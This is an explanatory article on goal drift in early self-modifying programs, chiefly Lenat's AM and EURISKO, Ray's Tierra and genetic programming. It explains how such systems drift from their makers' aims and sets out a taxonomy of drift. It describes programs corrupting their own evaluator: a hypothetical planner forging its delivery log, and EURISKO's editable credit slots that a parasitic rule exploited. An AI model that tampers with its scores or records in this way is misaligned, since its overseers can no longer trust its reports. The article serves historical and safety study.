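# Goal drift in early self-modifying programs and artificial life systems

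## What did these programs change about themselves, and what were their goals?

A self-modifying program changes the rules or code that govern its later behaviour, sometimes including the rules by which it makes those changes. Researchers built many such programs between the 1950s and the 1990s, for different reasons. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built AM (1976) to discover mathematics, and then EURISKO to discover better methods of discovery as well. John Holland and John Koza bred rules and whole programs to perform tasks. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, put one small self-copying program into a block of computer memory to see what would evolve from it. In the evolutionary systems, no single program needs to edit itself, because the population replaces its code from one generation to the next.

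Many of these systems developed in directions their makers had not intended. Goal drift, broadly defined, is a growing gap between what a changing system promotes and its intended aim. The intended aim is what the people running the system wanted from it, whether or not they wrote it into the program. Often they could not, because an aim such as "find interesting mathematics" is not an instruction a computer could execute. The programmer instead picked a measurable quantity, called the proxy, to stand in for the aim. The evaluator is the part of the system that computes the proxy and so determines what the system keeps, copies or discards.

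### Code that a program can edit

Most programming languages keep a program's instructions apart from the data it works on. Lisp, the language of AM and EURISKO, does not. Its designer, McCarthy (1979), in *History of Lisp*, counted among its defining ideas that Lisp programs take the form of Lisp data. Both are lists in brackets, with the operation in front, so that x + 3y + z becomes (PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z). A program can take such a list apart, swap some of its pieces and pass the result to a function named eval, which runs it. Three lines are enough:

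```
(setq rule '(TIMES X Y))
(setq rule (subst 'X 'Y rule))
(eval rule)
```

The first line stores the formula "X times Y" under the name "rule" without running it. The second replaces Y with X, giving (TIMES X X), so the code now squares one number instead of multiplying two. The third runs the edited formula, which returns 25 if X is 5. Lenat (1983) explained in *EURISKO* that AM's basic operations were roughly this sort of edit to the pieces of Lisp that defined its mathematical concepts.

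A program can easily edit itself, but few edits are useful. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes ordinary machine code as "brittle" because almost none of the possible programs work, and a random change will almost certainly break one that does. A self-modifying system therefore needs a way to find the rare changes worth keeping. The early systems used heuristic search, evolution, or a mixture of the two.

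### Search by rules of thumb

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), divided a problem into a test, which recognises a solution, and a generator, which produces candidates. A test alone is of little help in chess. Anyone can check a position for checkmate, but nobody had a generator that produced only winning moves, so a program had to try alternatives. If each position allows 30 continuations, looking four moves ahead produces 30^4, or 810,000, positions. Newell and Simon reported that some chess programs of the time searched trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They argued that intelligence in a machine with limited time lies in choosing well what to do next.

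A heuristic is a rule of thumb that helps with this choice by suggesting, pruning or judging steps in a search. A simple one from Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) is to take an operation on two things of the same kind and see what happens when both are the same thing. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring, which is the edit in the three lines above. Another of Lenat's heuristics is to look at extreme cases. Someone who sorts numbers by how many divisors they have and looks at the groups with very few will find the primes, which have exactly two divisors.

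AM had no test for success, unlike Newell and Simon's problems. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he chose mathematical research because one plays around with concepts there without "any particular goal in mind" (Johnson 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). The aim was to find interesting mathematics in general. AM's heuristics proposed tasks and rated how promising they were, and the program had to rely on those ratings in place of a definite test such as checkmate in chess.

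### Evolution with and without a score

Evolution requires replication, variation and selection, and it can occur in any system that has all three, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In a computer, replication can mean copying a data structure, and variation can mean randomly changing the copy (mutation) or combining parts from two parents (recombination). Selection then determines which candidates are copied, and the cycle repeats. When the candidates are computer programs, the method is called genetic programming.

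Selection can be artificial or natural. Horse breeders who want speed practise artificial selection by mating their fastest animals. Digital evolution can do the same with a fitness function, which scores each candidate and so sets its chance of having offspring. To evolve a steady gait for a walking robot, for instance, a researcher might score each candidate controller by the distance the robot covers before it falls. That score is the only information the system gets about what the researcher wants. Lehman and colleagues, who collected anecdotes from people in the field, remark that the results often reveal a wide gap between what researchers asked for and what they thought they were asking for.

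Natural selection in a computer uses no fitness score. Ray objected that in most simulations of evolution, the simulator copies the organisms and chooses the survivors by built-in criteria, which leaves the organisms no freedom to "invent their own fitness functions". In Ray's own system, Tierra, each digital organism is a program that has to copy itself while competing with others for memory and processor time. Ray (1996) wrote in *Tierra* that the ability to replicate was the system's only clearly defined fitness criterion.

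Under this criterion, a small difference in copying speed can decide which program survives. Suppose one program needs ten seconds to double its numbers and a rival needs nine. After 90 seconds, starting from one copy of each, there are 512 of the slower kind and 1,024 of the faster. After fifteen minutes with unlimited memory, the faster kind would outnumber the slower by more than a thousand to one. In practice memory runs out, and then the slower kind disappears. The outcome doesn't depend on whether either program does anything people would find useful. Ray concluded in *Digital Husbandry* (1995) that digital organisms that evolve freely do no "useful" work, and that people who want work from them must breed them for it, as they breed dogs, cattle and rice.

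Some systems fall in between. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* describes an experiment in which Hillis bred sorting programs alongside lists of numbers, rewarding the programs for sorting the lists and the lists for making the programs fail. Each side's success depended on the other, much as in nature, but the experimenter had still fixed the rules for scoring them. Without such fixed rules, an individual's fitness depends on its neighbours and changes whenever they do, so the population has no fixed optimum to evolve toward.

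### Four questions for comparing the systems

Programs as different as AM and Tierra can be compared by asking the same four questions about each: what can change, what evaluates the changes, whether the part that changes can modify the part that evaluates, and whether a person is watching.

AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics, while EURISKO could change both. In standard genetic programming, the candidate programs change, but the breeding procedure stays as the researcher wrote it. Depending on the system, a fitness function, a set of ratings, a person's taste, or simply competition to leave copies determines which variants succeed.

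Write access matters because a rule that can alter the scores used to judge it can succeed either by doing good work or by altering the scores, and the second is often much easier to stumble on. Designers can prevent this by putting the evaluator in protected code, which the rest of the system cannot change. EURISKO's evaluations had no such protection, since each heuristic's Worth, a score from 0 to 1000, sat in a slot that other heuristics could edit. Even when a design includes protection, bugs can let programs get around it. Lehman and colleagues give a whole category of their anecdotes to evolved programs that exploited bugs nobody knew about, so the answer to the third question has to come from what the programs could actually do.

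Lenat left EURISKO running overnight and read the results each morning, encouraging fruitful conjectures and weeding out mistakes. When the program's design won a tournament of the space-war game Traveller in 1981, he credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%. Such supervision can stop drift early, but it also makes it hard to know how far the program would have drifted on its own, or how much it would have achieved.

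All four questions involve the problem of credit assignment. When a system succeeds after many of its parts have acted, it is hard to determine which parts deserve the reward. Any method of assigning credit leaves room for parasites, which are rules or programs that gain credit, computing time or copies from the work of others without contributing anything.

### Four kinds of drift

These episodes involve at least four different failures, though people often tell them as a single story about programs that got out of hand. An imaginary case helps to separate the failures. Suppose a self-modifying program plans routes for delivery vans. Its owners want parcels to reach customers quickly, and the program keeps any change to itself that lowers the average delivery time recorded in a log.

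- *Corrupting the evaluator* means changing the measurement or the record so that it no longer reports what it should. One of the planner's rules overwrites the log, and every delivery now appears to have taken one minute.
- *Satisfying the proxy and missing the aim* leaves the measurement accurate. The planner stops serving remote villages, and the average time in the log truly falls.
- *Growth that serves no aim* adds material without adding performance. The planner's rulebook swells from fifty rules to five thousand, most of which never affect a route, while the vans arrive no sooner than before.
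- *Replacement of the aim by survival or copying* occurs when the parts that spread are simply those that are good at spreading. Rules that insert copies of themselves into the planner multiply until the computer spends its day copying rules, and the vans stand in the yard.

Different failures need different remedies. Protecting the log would stop the forged entries but would not help the villages, whose owners need a better measure. Useless growth, usually called bloat in genetic programming, may leave the score unchanged while making the program slower and its code unreadable. Copying can take over even in a system that has no score for its designers to get wrong. Real cases can also combine several kinds of failure. For example, a parasite that forges its record to get itself copied belongs under both the first heading and the last.

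### Drift without a goal inside the program

"Goal drift" is a later term, which writers on AI safety now use mainly for language-model agents, programs in which a model such as GPT or Claude carries out a task over many steps. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agents that take over drift from a weaker agent's transcript, and *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to coding agents that break a standing instruction more often as work goes on. The agents' code and trained weights stay the same during these tests, and only the text they work from grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic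 AI* describes a situation closer to EURISKO's, warning that an agent that edits its own prompt or weights may drift from its original objective.

The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) uses "goal drift" only for objectives that change over time. It separately classifies proxy gaming, where a system scores well on a measure without achieving the measure's purpose. The broad sense of "goal drift" covers both because they are hard to distinguish in the older systems, where a fixed proxy can lead a changing population further from the aim with every generation.

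A program can undergo goal drift in the broad sense without having a goal of its own. Drift in this sense means that a system changes in a direction that departs from what its makers wanted. It requires people with an aim and a process that favours some changes over others. An organism in Tierra, for example, is a string of machine instructions, none of which represents an aim. Suppose dog breeders want healthy companions, but show judges reward flat faces. After enough generations the dogs struggle to breathe, even though no dog ever aimed at a flat face. Arike and colleagues similarly judge drift in language models from behaviour, without making claims about inner states.

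This argument applies less where the makers wanted little more than to see what would evolve, because the system then had little to drift from. Ray hoped Tierra would produce growing diversity and structures that nobody had designed, so the parasites that appeared in it were a success by that standard.

### The systems in order of date

The dates are those of first publication unless the entry gives another event.

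- 1954: Nils Barricelli's self-copying patterns of numbers, which competed for space in a computer's memory. Barricelli published a further account in 1957.
- 1975: Holland's genetic algorithms. Classifier systems, which breed sets of if-then rules and share out credit among them, followed within a few years.
- 1976: AM, accepted as Lenat's doctoral thesis. Lenat conceived EURISKO in the same year.
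- 1981: EURISKO's first win in the Traveller tournament. Lenat's main account of the program appeared in 1983.
- 1991: Ray's Tierra.
- 1992: Koza's book on genetic programming.
- 1994: Karl Sims's virtual creatures, simulated bodies that evolved to compete in a set contest, and Avida, a system modelled on Tierra in which Adami and Brown, in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, also bred organisms for simple computations.

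## Why did AM run out of discoveries when its rules never changed?

AM's heuristics determined which mathematical ideas it pursued, and it could not rewrite them. In about an hour of computing time, it went from sets to numbers, arithmetic and primes. After that, a growing share of its new concepts was worthless. Since AM could not tamper with its own evaluator, something else must have caused the decline.

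### Concepts, heuristics and the agenda

Lenat (1976) started AM with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, union and equality, but nothing about numbers or proof. Each concept was a frame, a data structure with about 25 named slots. The frame AM later built for prime numbers held definitions, examples such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, non-examples such as 12, related concepts, conjectures and a Worth of 800. Most slots of the starting concepts were blank. AM worked only by choosing a slot and trying to fill it, which often meant creating a new concept with blank slots of its own.

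AM used its heuristics to identify slots to work on and kept the resulting tasks on a list called the agenda. Each task had a list of reasons for doing it and a priority computed from them. AM repeatedly took the task with the highest priority and ran the heuristics relevant to it, which could fill a slot, define a new concept or add more tasks. For example, if AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added the task of generalising it, because a slightly less restrictive concept might be more interesting. A task's priority rose when several heuristics added it for different reasons, and AM gave higher-priority tasks more time and memory.

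Lenat gave the number of heuristics as 250 in the thesis summary, 242 in the description of the thesis's appendix, and 243 in a 1980 paper.

AM's single aim, Lenat wrote, was to "maximize the interestingness level of the activities it performs", and it had no test for success. Interestingness was thus the proxy for good mathematics, and the heuristics that rated concepts and tasks were the evaluator. One of them rated an operation more highly if its inputs and outputs were the same kind of thing. AM could raise or lower a concept's Worth as results came in, but it could not edit the rules for doing so. The closest it came was using a few heuristics that attached notes to new concepts. When AM defined primes, for instance, one added a note that conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division would probably be useful.

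### From sets to prime numbers

The path to numbers began with a failure. AM looked for examples of equal objects, found hardly any, and so put "generalise equality" on its agenda. In simplified Lisp, a test for whether two lists are equal looks like this:

```
(defun same (x y)
  (cond ((or (atom x) (atom y)) (eq x y))
        (t (and (same (car x) (car y))
                (same (cdr x) (cdr y))))))
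```

Here "car" means the first item of a list and "cdr" means the rest. The program compares the first items of two lists, then applies itself to the rest. Deleting the comparison of first items leaves a test for equal length, because the program then checks only that both lists run out together. Deleting the comparison of the rest instead leaves a test for whether the lists start with the same item. AM produced both generalisations, along with "some losers", according to *Results* (1976), a draft chapter of Lenat's thesis.

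AM then applied an operation called Canonize to the strict test and the looser one. Canonize searches for a way to rewrite objects so that any two that pass the looser test become strictly equal. For lists of equal length, it replaced every item with the symbol T, which turns both (A B C) and (X Y Z) into (T T T). These strings of T's behave like whole numbers, and the user renamed them "Numbers".

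AM arrived at arithmetic by restricting its existing operations to the new objects. Combining (T T) and (T T T) gives five T's, which is addition. Replacing each T in (T T) with (T T T) gives ((T T T) (T T T)), and removing the inner brackets leaves six T's, which is multiplication. AM later reached multiplication by three other routes, and their agreement raised multiplication's Worth.

AM factored numbers by running multiplication backwards, and for 12 it listed (12), (2 6), (2 2 3) and (3 4). It then defined the divisors of a number and grouped numbers by how many they had. No number had zero divisors, and only 1 had exactly one. Every number it found with three divisors, such as 49 or 169, was a perfect square whose square root had exactly two divisors. AM raised the interestingness of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user named them "Primes".

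AM next looked for factor lists that contained only primes. It found exactly one for each number above 1 that it tried, so it conjectured that every number above 1 has a unique prime factorisation. AM could not prove anything, so its only evidence was 17 examples. In a parallel investigation of sums, it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

### The decline

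A typical run covered about 200 tasks and ended with about 300 concepts. *Results* gives Lenat's estimate that the new ones comprised 25 winners, 100 acceptable concepts and 60 losers, so about two-thirds were good. An earlier draft, *Evaluating AM* (1976), is harsher, counting at least fifty acceptable concepts out of a hundred or so and fifty "real losers". According to Lenat's thesis, AM's performance got worse and worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat added in 1980 that the share of useless definitions rose sharply in number theory.

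The bad concepts included numbers that are both odd and even. AM also defined prime triples, three primes spaced two apart, and conjectured that 3, 5, 7 is the only one. This is true, because one of any three numbers spaced that way is divisible by 3, but AM could not find the reason. It also invented an operation that tested whether two sets were equal and inserted the answer, true or false, into a third set. Another operation came from composing "compose" with itself, and AM then composed the result with itself.

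AM's runs ended when the computer ran out of memory, so nobody saw what a much longer run would have produced. But *Results* notes that performance began to degrade before memory ran out.

Badly chosen scores were probably not the cause. Lenat reset the Worth of all 115 starting concepts to 200 and ran AM again. It made largely the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long, and many Worths ended close to their values in the original run. Discoveries also took about three times as long when AM chose at random among the top 20 tasks instead of always taking the first. AM could tolerate a good deal of noise in its scores as long as its heuristics supplied sensible reasons.

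### Rules for sets, applied to numbers

Lenat's earlier explanation was that AM's heuristics did not fit its new subject, numbers. AM stored each heuristic with the most general concept it applied to, and more specialised concepts inherited it. This worked well for sets. But Lenat pointed out that AM defined prime pairs (primes that differ by two) in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, and so on down through multiplication and addition to the union of sets, which was the first concept in the chain with a few heuristics of its own. This left AM with very general rules for numbers. Most of its rules were of this kind, with 121 belonging to "any concept" and 24 to any concept that was an activity.

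The rule to generalise any concept with few examples helped AM at first, leading it from equality to equal length, and so to numbers. Lenat judged the same rule useful in set theory but "worse than useless" in number theory. Rare kinds of number, such as primes and perfect squares, are often the ones worth studying, and generalising a contradictory test like "both odd and even", which no number can pass, gains nothing. Lenat compared this to drawing a diagram to check a conjecture, which works well in plane geometry but misleads in topology, because the curves people naturally draw are much smoother than the ones a theorem has to cover.

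Lenat called heuristics "compiled hindsight". They record what would have helped in past work, so a program entering a new field has no heuristics made for that field. AM could not write new ones, and Lenat had not expected that it would need to.

The geometry experiments give this explanation some support, although Lenat's accounts of them differ in tone. In his thesis, he wrote that AM worked on elementary plane geometry almost as productively as on its original subject after he added a couple of dozen geometric concepts. By 1980 he was reporting that the program soon thrashed there too, and that only geometry-specific heuristics would have prevented the collapse. Both accounts can be true if AM made a few easy discoveries before it began to thrash.

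### Short programs and lucky edits

Lenat's later explanation, which came out of the struggle to build EURISKO, concerned how AM made new concepts. He now described AM as "an automatic programming system" that modified pieces of Lisp. Because Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, a small change to the code for one mathematical concept had an unusually good chance of producing another. In the list-equality program above, for example, one of the two possible deletions of a comparison produces a test for equal length, which is a step toward arithmetic.

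Small changes to a concept's definition are more likely to produce another meaningful concept when the definition is short. When a concept takes a few lines of Lisp, each line matters mathematically, and removing or replacing one often leaves a meaningful program. AM built its later concepts out of earlier ones, and their definitions grew to half a page. Most small changes to code of that length either break it or alter some detail of no mathematical interest.

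If AM stalled because its heuristics were poorly matched to number theory, adding good number theory heuristics should have revived it. If it stalled because its definitions had grown too long, it would have needed a more compact language in which small edits to number theory concepts were meaningful again. We can't tell from AM's ordinary runs which explanation is right, because the concepts furthest from set theory also tended to have the longest definitions. The geometry run somewhat favors the first explanation, since Lenat had written the geometry concepts afresh and AM still ran into trouble soon, but it was one informal experiment.

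Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained in 1987 that Lenat had given two different explanations and that nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to test them. He considered AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because these studies were missing.

### Haase's Cyrano

The closest follow-up came from Ken Haase at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was building Cyrano, a reimplementation of EURISKO. An early prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) accepted the explanation from Lisp but thought it incomplete. Multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts, and divisors five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase was more impressed that AM defined numbers and primes and then used them as the vocabulary for further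 discoveries.

A program that works this way changes its own search space as it runs. Haase concluded that its representation has to stay consistent over generations, meaning that each round must produce concepts that the next can work on. AM's rule for restricting an operation meets this requirement. Restricting addition to primes, for example, produces another operation, which AM can study and restrict again.

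In the working paper *Discovery Systems: From AM to CYRANO*, Haase (1987) explained that AM's Canonize operation could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists, such as reordering, adding or deleting items. It turned lists into numbers, but each number was a list of identical T's, which had no structure left for Canonize to work on. AM therefore used Canonize productively only once, to create the numbers on which all its number theory rested. A more general version might have gone on to define rational numbers as pairs of whole numbers, by grouping pairs such as 1/2 and 2/4 that stand for the same quantity.

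This analysis suggests a second cause of the mismatch between concepts and heuristics. Heuristics can fall behind their subject because the program lacks experience of it, as Lenat thought, but also because the program's successes are in a form that its rules can't process. Haase designed Cyrano to avoid the second problem by representing every new concept in a common network of types. It is unclear whether this would have kept discovery going, because in 1987 the program had not advanced far enough to show how it should choose among the many concepts it could form.

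### How far can the record be trusted?

All these explanations assume that AM worked roughly as Lenat described. Ritchie and Hanna challenged this in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). Lenat and Brown replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

Ritchie and Hanna objected that AM was less simple and uniform than Lenat's thesis claimed. Lenat had written that the whole control structure consisted of choosing the top task and carrying it out. But some heuristics were mixed into the control code rather than written as separate rules, and some depended on the history of the run in ways the published rule format could not express.

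They also found that many of the published rules used undefined phrases, such as "very similar", so AM's discoveries might have depended largely on procedures that Lenat never described. Lenat had a partial answer in his thesis, where "very few examples" corresponded to a numerical threshold of at most 5%. In at least that case, the code was more precise than the English, but readers who had only the English could not check the other phrases.

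The charge of hidden guidance is more serious. One rule raised the priority of any task about a concept the user had recently mentioned, so a user who named a promising concept could steer the program without meaning to. Lenat's chapter *Results* says AM received "no help from the user" in its best run, but the task list for that run shows the user supplying algorithms for square roots, factors and divisors. AM had already found examples of all three, slowly, so this help probably affected speed more than direction. Still, his chapter *Evaluating AM* goes too far in attributing every discovery to "totally unguided" runs.

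Lenat considered it unfair to give AM guidance that could help in only one situation, but Haase found that Canonize had in practice helped in only one.

In their reply, Lenat and Brown partly conceded the criticism of what AM's discoveries meant. They accepted that any system generating enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as sophisticated mathematics. They thought this was interesting in itself, and a reason to look for other languages in which short programs are so often useful. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries. For AM, much of the meaning came from Lenat, who recognised strings of T's as numbers and typed in the name.

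Haase called Ritchie and Hanna's criticisms careful and well thought out, but suggested they were a theorist's complaint about experimenters. The partial success of his Cyrano prototype shows that the basic method was real, although Haase had talked with Lenat and used EURISKO as well as reading the published reports. The criticisms weaken the claim that AM reached number theory on its own. They do much less damage to Lenat's account of the decline, which he had no motive to invent because it counted against his thesis.

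### A fixed evaluator on new ground

AM's heuristics stayed the same throughout a run, but the concepts they worked on changed, so they no longer picked out good mathematics as reliably. This is goal drift in the broad sense, and it did not require a corrupted score or a program that sought one.

In one episode, AM combined the empty set with one concept after another and got the empty set each time. A mathematician would state the general fact after a few cases and move on. AM rated each new case as a fresh success, and the priority of its best task rose while it learned nothing. Lenat stopped most such loops by adding a heuristic against repetitive behaviour, so a person had noticed and corrected the mismatch between AM's ratings and its purpose.

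AM's ratings still often identified a poor concept once AM had tried it. According to *Evaluating AM*, the losing concepts ended with much lower Worth than the winners, and AM spent an average of only 1.5 tasks on each, about half as many as on a winner. But the heuristics behind these ratings also generated the ideas to try, so when they stopped fitting the subject, AM had to sort through far more bad ideas to find a good one.

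AM was already unable to change its heuristics, so putting them in protected code could not have prevented any of this. It needed new rules for number theory, and Lenat tried to solve the problem with EURISKO, a program that could write such rules itself.

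## How did EURISKO rewrite its own rules?

EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so the operations it used on a mathematical idea could also work on a rule. Lenat had expected this to be simple, but when he applied AM's heuristics to one another in 1976, "time after time, the results were terrible," he recalled in 1983.

The rules, like AM's later concepts, were too long to edit in this way. Each had one IF part and one THEN part, which often ran to more than a page of Lisp. In 1979, Lenat first considered changing the language the rules were written in.

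### Cutting rules into slots

Each concept in EURISKO is a unit, a frame like AM's. Lenat made every heuristic a unit too, and divided its IF and THEN parts among dozens of kinds of slot. In a 1981 report, Lenat printed the rule that had led AM from equality to equal length. The "predicate" in it is a test that returns true or false. Shortened and reworded, the unit looks like this:

```
NAME:                    Generalize-rare-predicate
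IF just finished:        a task about some predicate P
IF truly relevant:       P comes out true less than 5% of the time
IF resources available:  10 seconds, 300 memory cells
THEN add task:           look for generalisations of P
THEN modify slots:       cut P's Worth by 10%
GOOD EXAMPLE:            Set-Equality to Same-Length
BAD EXAMPLE:             Set-Equality to Same-First-Element
WORTH:                   600
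```

Each entry in a heuristic was short, and its slot showed what kind of entry it was. Changing 5% to 2% in an entry, for example, gave a stricter rule that still ran. As Lenat added slots, the average piece of code in a heuristic shrank from 60 lines to three, and the old editing operations began to produce a high percentage of good rules. He explained that the program now had some information about what it was editing. An entry in the slot for defining new concepts, for instance, always had the same format and purpose and took about ten seconds to run per concept.

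Lenat found new slots by looking for code that many rules shared. For example, many rules printed a message just before finishing, so he created a slot for final messages and moved the printing code there. EURISKO learned to propose slots too, and on average it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

With enough slots, EURISKO could store a whole rule as a single entry. For example, it found that when it defined one concept in terms of another, the good conjectures about the new concept usually involved the old one. It recorded this by adding the name of one slot to the unit describing another slot, and from then on it looked first for conjectures linking a new concept to the concepts in its definition. AM had no such rule, so although it defined primes through divisors, it had no basis for treating unique factorisation, which concerns multiplication, as more promising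 than Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns addition.

EURISKO's attempts to edit ordinary Lisp code support Lenat's explanation. He gave it units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of its own. Lisp's EQUAL test compares the contents of two structures, while its faster EQ test checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO conjectured that EQ was the stricter test and began swapping the two in its own code. Most swaps to EQUAL were useless and most swaps to EQ introduced bugs, though a few helped. In the same experiments, EURISKO discovered atoms, Lisp's indivisible objects, and then damaged its running environment by overwriting parts of them. Lenat reported that it succeeded at automatic programming only with functions coded as units.

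He gave no success rates for the long and short formats, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Scores and creators

Besides Worth, a unit could have a second score on the same scale, called MyWorth. In the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in Traveller, Worth recorded how useful energy guns were on a ship. MyWorth recorded how useful the unit itself had been to EURISKO, based on factors such as the processor time it had wasted and the interesting analogies built on it.

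The energy gun's two scores, Worth and MyWorth, both started at 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. EURISKO then spent some time comparing the gun with other weapons and found little, but MyWorth fell only to 400 because a bad weapon could still be a reasonable source of ideas. Lenat's accounts usually mention only Worth for heuristics, whose whole job is to help the program.

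Another slot, MyCreator, named a unit's creator, either the person who had typed it in or the heuristic that had produced it. According to Johnson, this slot held Lenat's name in every concept when the Traveller work began, but the names of heuristics gradually became more common. The slot helped EURISKO assign credit, because a heuristic could gain or lose Worth depending on how its creations turned out. Other heuristics could also edit the slot, which the parasitic rule H59 later exploited.

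### Topics, tasks and rules

EURISKO ran as three nested loops. Each selected something to work on, executed it, and then carried out a post-mortem.

EURISKO's outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and worked on it for minutes to, in rare cases, days of processor time. The middle loop took a task from that topic's agenda, such as finding prime numbers that read the same in both directions. The inner loop chose heuristics for the task and ran them one by one, usually for about a minute each.

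Before starting a task, EURISKO recalculated the task's rating, because the reasons for doing it might be out of date. If the rating fell below that of the second task in the queue, EURISKO put the first task back and tried again. Otherwise, it gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept and to more general concepts. A quick test discarded most of the irrelevant heuristics, and a slower test checked the rest. EURISKO then carried out the task by executing the THEN slots of the heuristics that remained.

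The post-mortem after a task recorded how long the task had taken and how many rules had succeeded. A failed task usually returned to the agenda along with new tasks that might make it possible. If the new tasks succeeded, the original task's priority rose.

Lenat also stored EURISKO's control loops as units, because he wanted the program to improve its own control code. He reported that this "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Storing the loops as units did let EURISKO explain what it was doing, detect some infinite loops from unusual running times, and correct rules whose quick test took longer than the slow one. But the useful changes it made to itself were to its heuristics and slots, and it made them within loops that Lenat had written.

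For four decades, outsiders could not check any of this against the program. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* (White_Flame, 2023) describes finding the files in an archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. The program runs again in Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used.

### Rules applied to rules

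In EURISKO, the same heuristic could work on a set, a warship, another heuristic or itself, and there was no separate class of rules for changing rules. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, called this the most important decision in the program's design.

One heuristic advised creating specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. It applied well to AM's operation "compose", which had produced some of AM's best and worst concepts. The heuristic was itself only occasionally useful, so EURISKO also applied it to itself, which produced 298 new rules. Lenat then restarted the program with just four of its self-written heuristics added, the ones with the highest Worth. One of them said to specialise only the slots that define a concept, and so to leave alone slots such as the English description. Lenat compared the two runs:

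| New rules produced | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Different in appearance only | 4 | 4 |
| Same actions, but in fewer situations | 180 | 9 |
| Too narrow ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **298** | **39** |

The second run found as many useful rules in 9 minutes of processor time as the first had in 34. This is the clearest measurement of EURISKO improving its own search, but Lenat tested the new heuristics on the same problem that had produced them, so the result doesn't show how well they would work elsewhere. The new heuristics also did little to stop harmful rules, and Lenat had to write four more by hand to block the harmful rules that remained.

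A rule could even replace itself with a modified copy. R26, a heuristic for creating new concepts, generated so many that it took a long time to run. When EURISKO applied R26 to itself, the result was a copy with an added condition that it run only when plenty of processor time was available. The copy gained Worth while the original lost it, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

### H12 and the rule against editing AND

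Lenat's best worked example of self-correction concerns a heuristic called H12. It had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record. EURISKO added this task to an agenda and later carried it out by changing H12's quick relevance test, which consisted of several conditions joined by AND. It replaced AND with OR, so that meeting any one condition would be enough to pass.

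The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it never passed the slower test any more often than H12 had. The quick test also took about as long as before, so the edit had gained nothing. EURISKO deleted the new rule and wrote several others, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- Never replace AND with OR in an IF slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise a heuristic's quick relevance test.
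- Never change the main connective in a slot.

Most of these bans were probably too broad, so EURISKO obeyed each one only with some probability and recorded the results. The first ban and a variant of the second became permanent.

The 1981 report describes a similar case with a more dangerous mutant. The edited heuristic was supposed to act only if the task was to specialise a concept AND no slot had yet been chosen for the purpose. EURISKO replaced AND with an operation that kept only the first condition. The heuristic then fired whether or not a slot had been chosen, and it flooded the system with new tasks and concepts. Another heuristic responded to the sudden growth in unexplored concepts by deleting the mutant and adding rules against such edits.

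These could be two separate incidents or two accounts of the same one. H12's mutant was merely useless, and ordinary record-keeping was enough to expose it. The mutant in the 1981 report did damage, and EURISKO recovered only because it already had a rule for detecting the symptoms.

Edits to AND are risky because it has two uses in Lisp. Sometimes it joins two independent conditions. In other cases the second condition is safe to evaluate only if the first is true, as when a program checks that a square lies on the board before looking at what is there. Removing the first check can then cause an error. EURISKO itself inferred a version of this distinction while editing Lisp functions, concluding that dropping a condition is likely to work only when the order of the conditions doesn't matter.

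EURISKO's errors were occasionally useful. While designing microchips, it dropped the conditions that kept a search within the edges of a grid, so cells on the right edge became neighbours of cells on the left. This led to a very small memory cell that would work only on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

### Five hundred hours of mathematics

EURISKO began with AM's set theory and 50 heuristics, which Lenat, Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon had condensed from most of AM's 243. The program spent about half its time repeating AM's results, about a quarter producing awful concepts, and about a quarter trying to produce new heuristics and slots.

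Lenat began a longer run with about 200 concepts, which also covered number theory. In about 500 hours, EURISKO considered another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting. People who later inspected those 200 agreed. They included 11 valuable new heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot, four of which applied only to heuristics.

One new heuristic was to look for a fast algorithm before using an inverse function even once. EURISKO derived it from cases such as multiplication, which is fast but whose inverse, finding every factorisation of a number, is slow. The advice is good and applies to any field with functions and inverses.

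AM had needed heuristics made for number theory, but Lenat wrote that EURISKO "sadly" devised no powerful new ones specific to that field or to set theory. He suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly for a program to find much by simple experiment, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. The first explanation is doubtful, because rules of thumb for number theory would have helped AM even if mathematicians already knew them. EURISKO showed that a program could write useful heuristics for itself, but it left AM's original problem largely unsolved.

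### The Traveller tournaments

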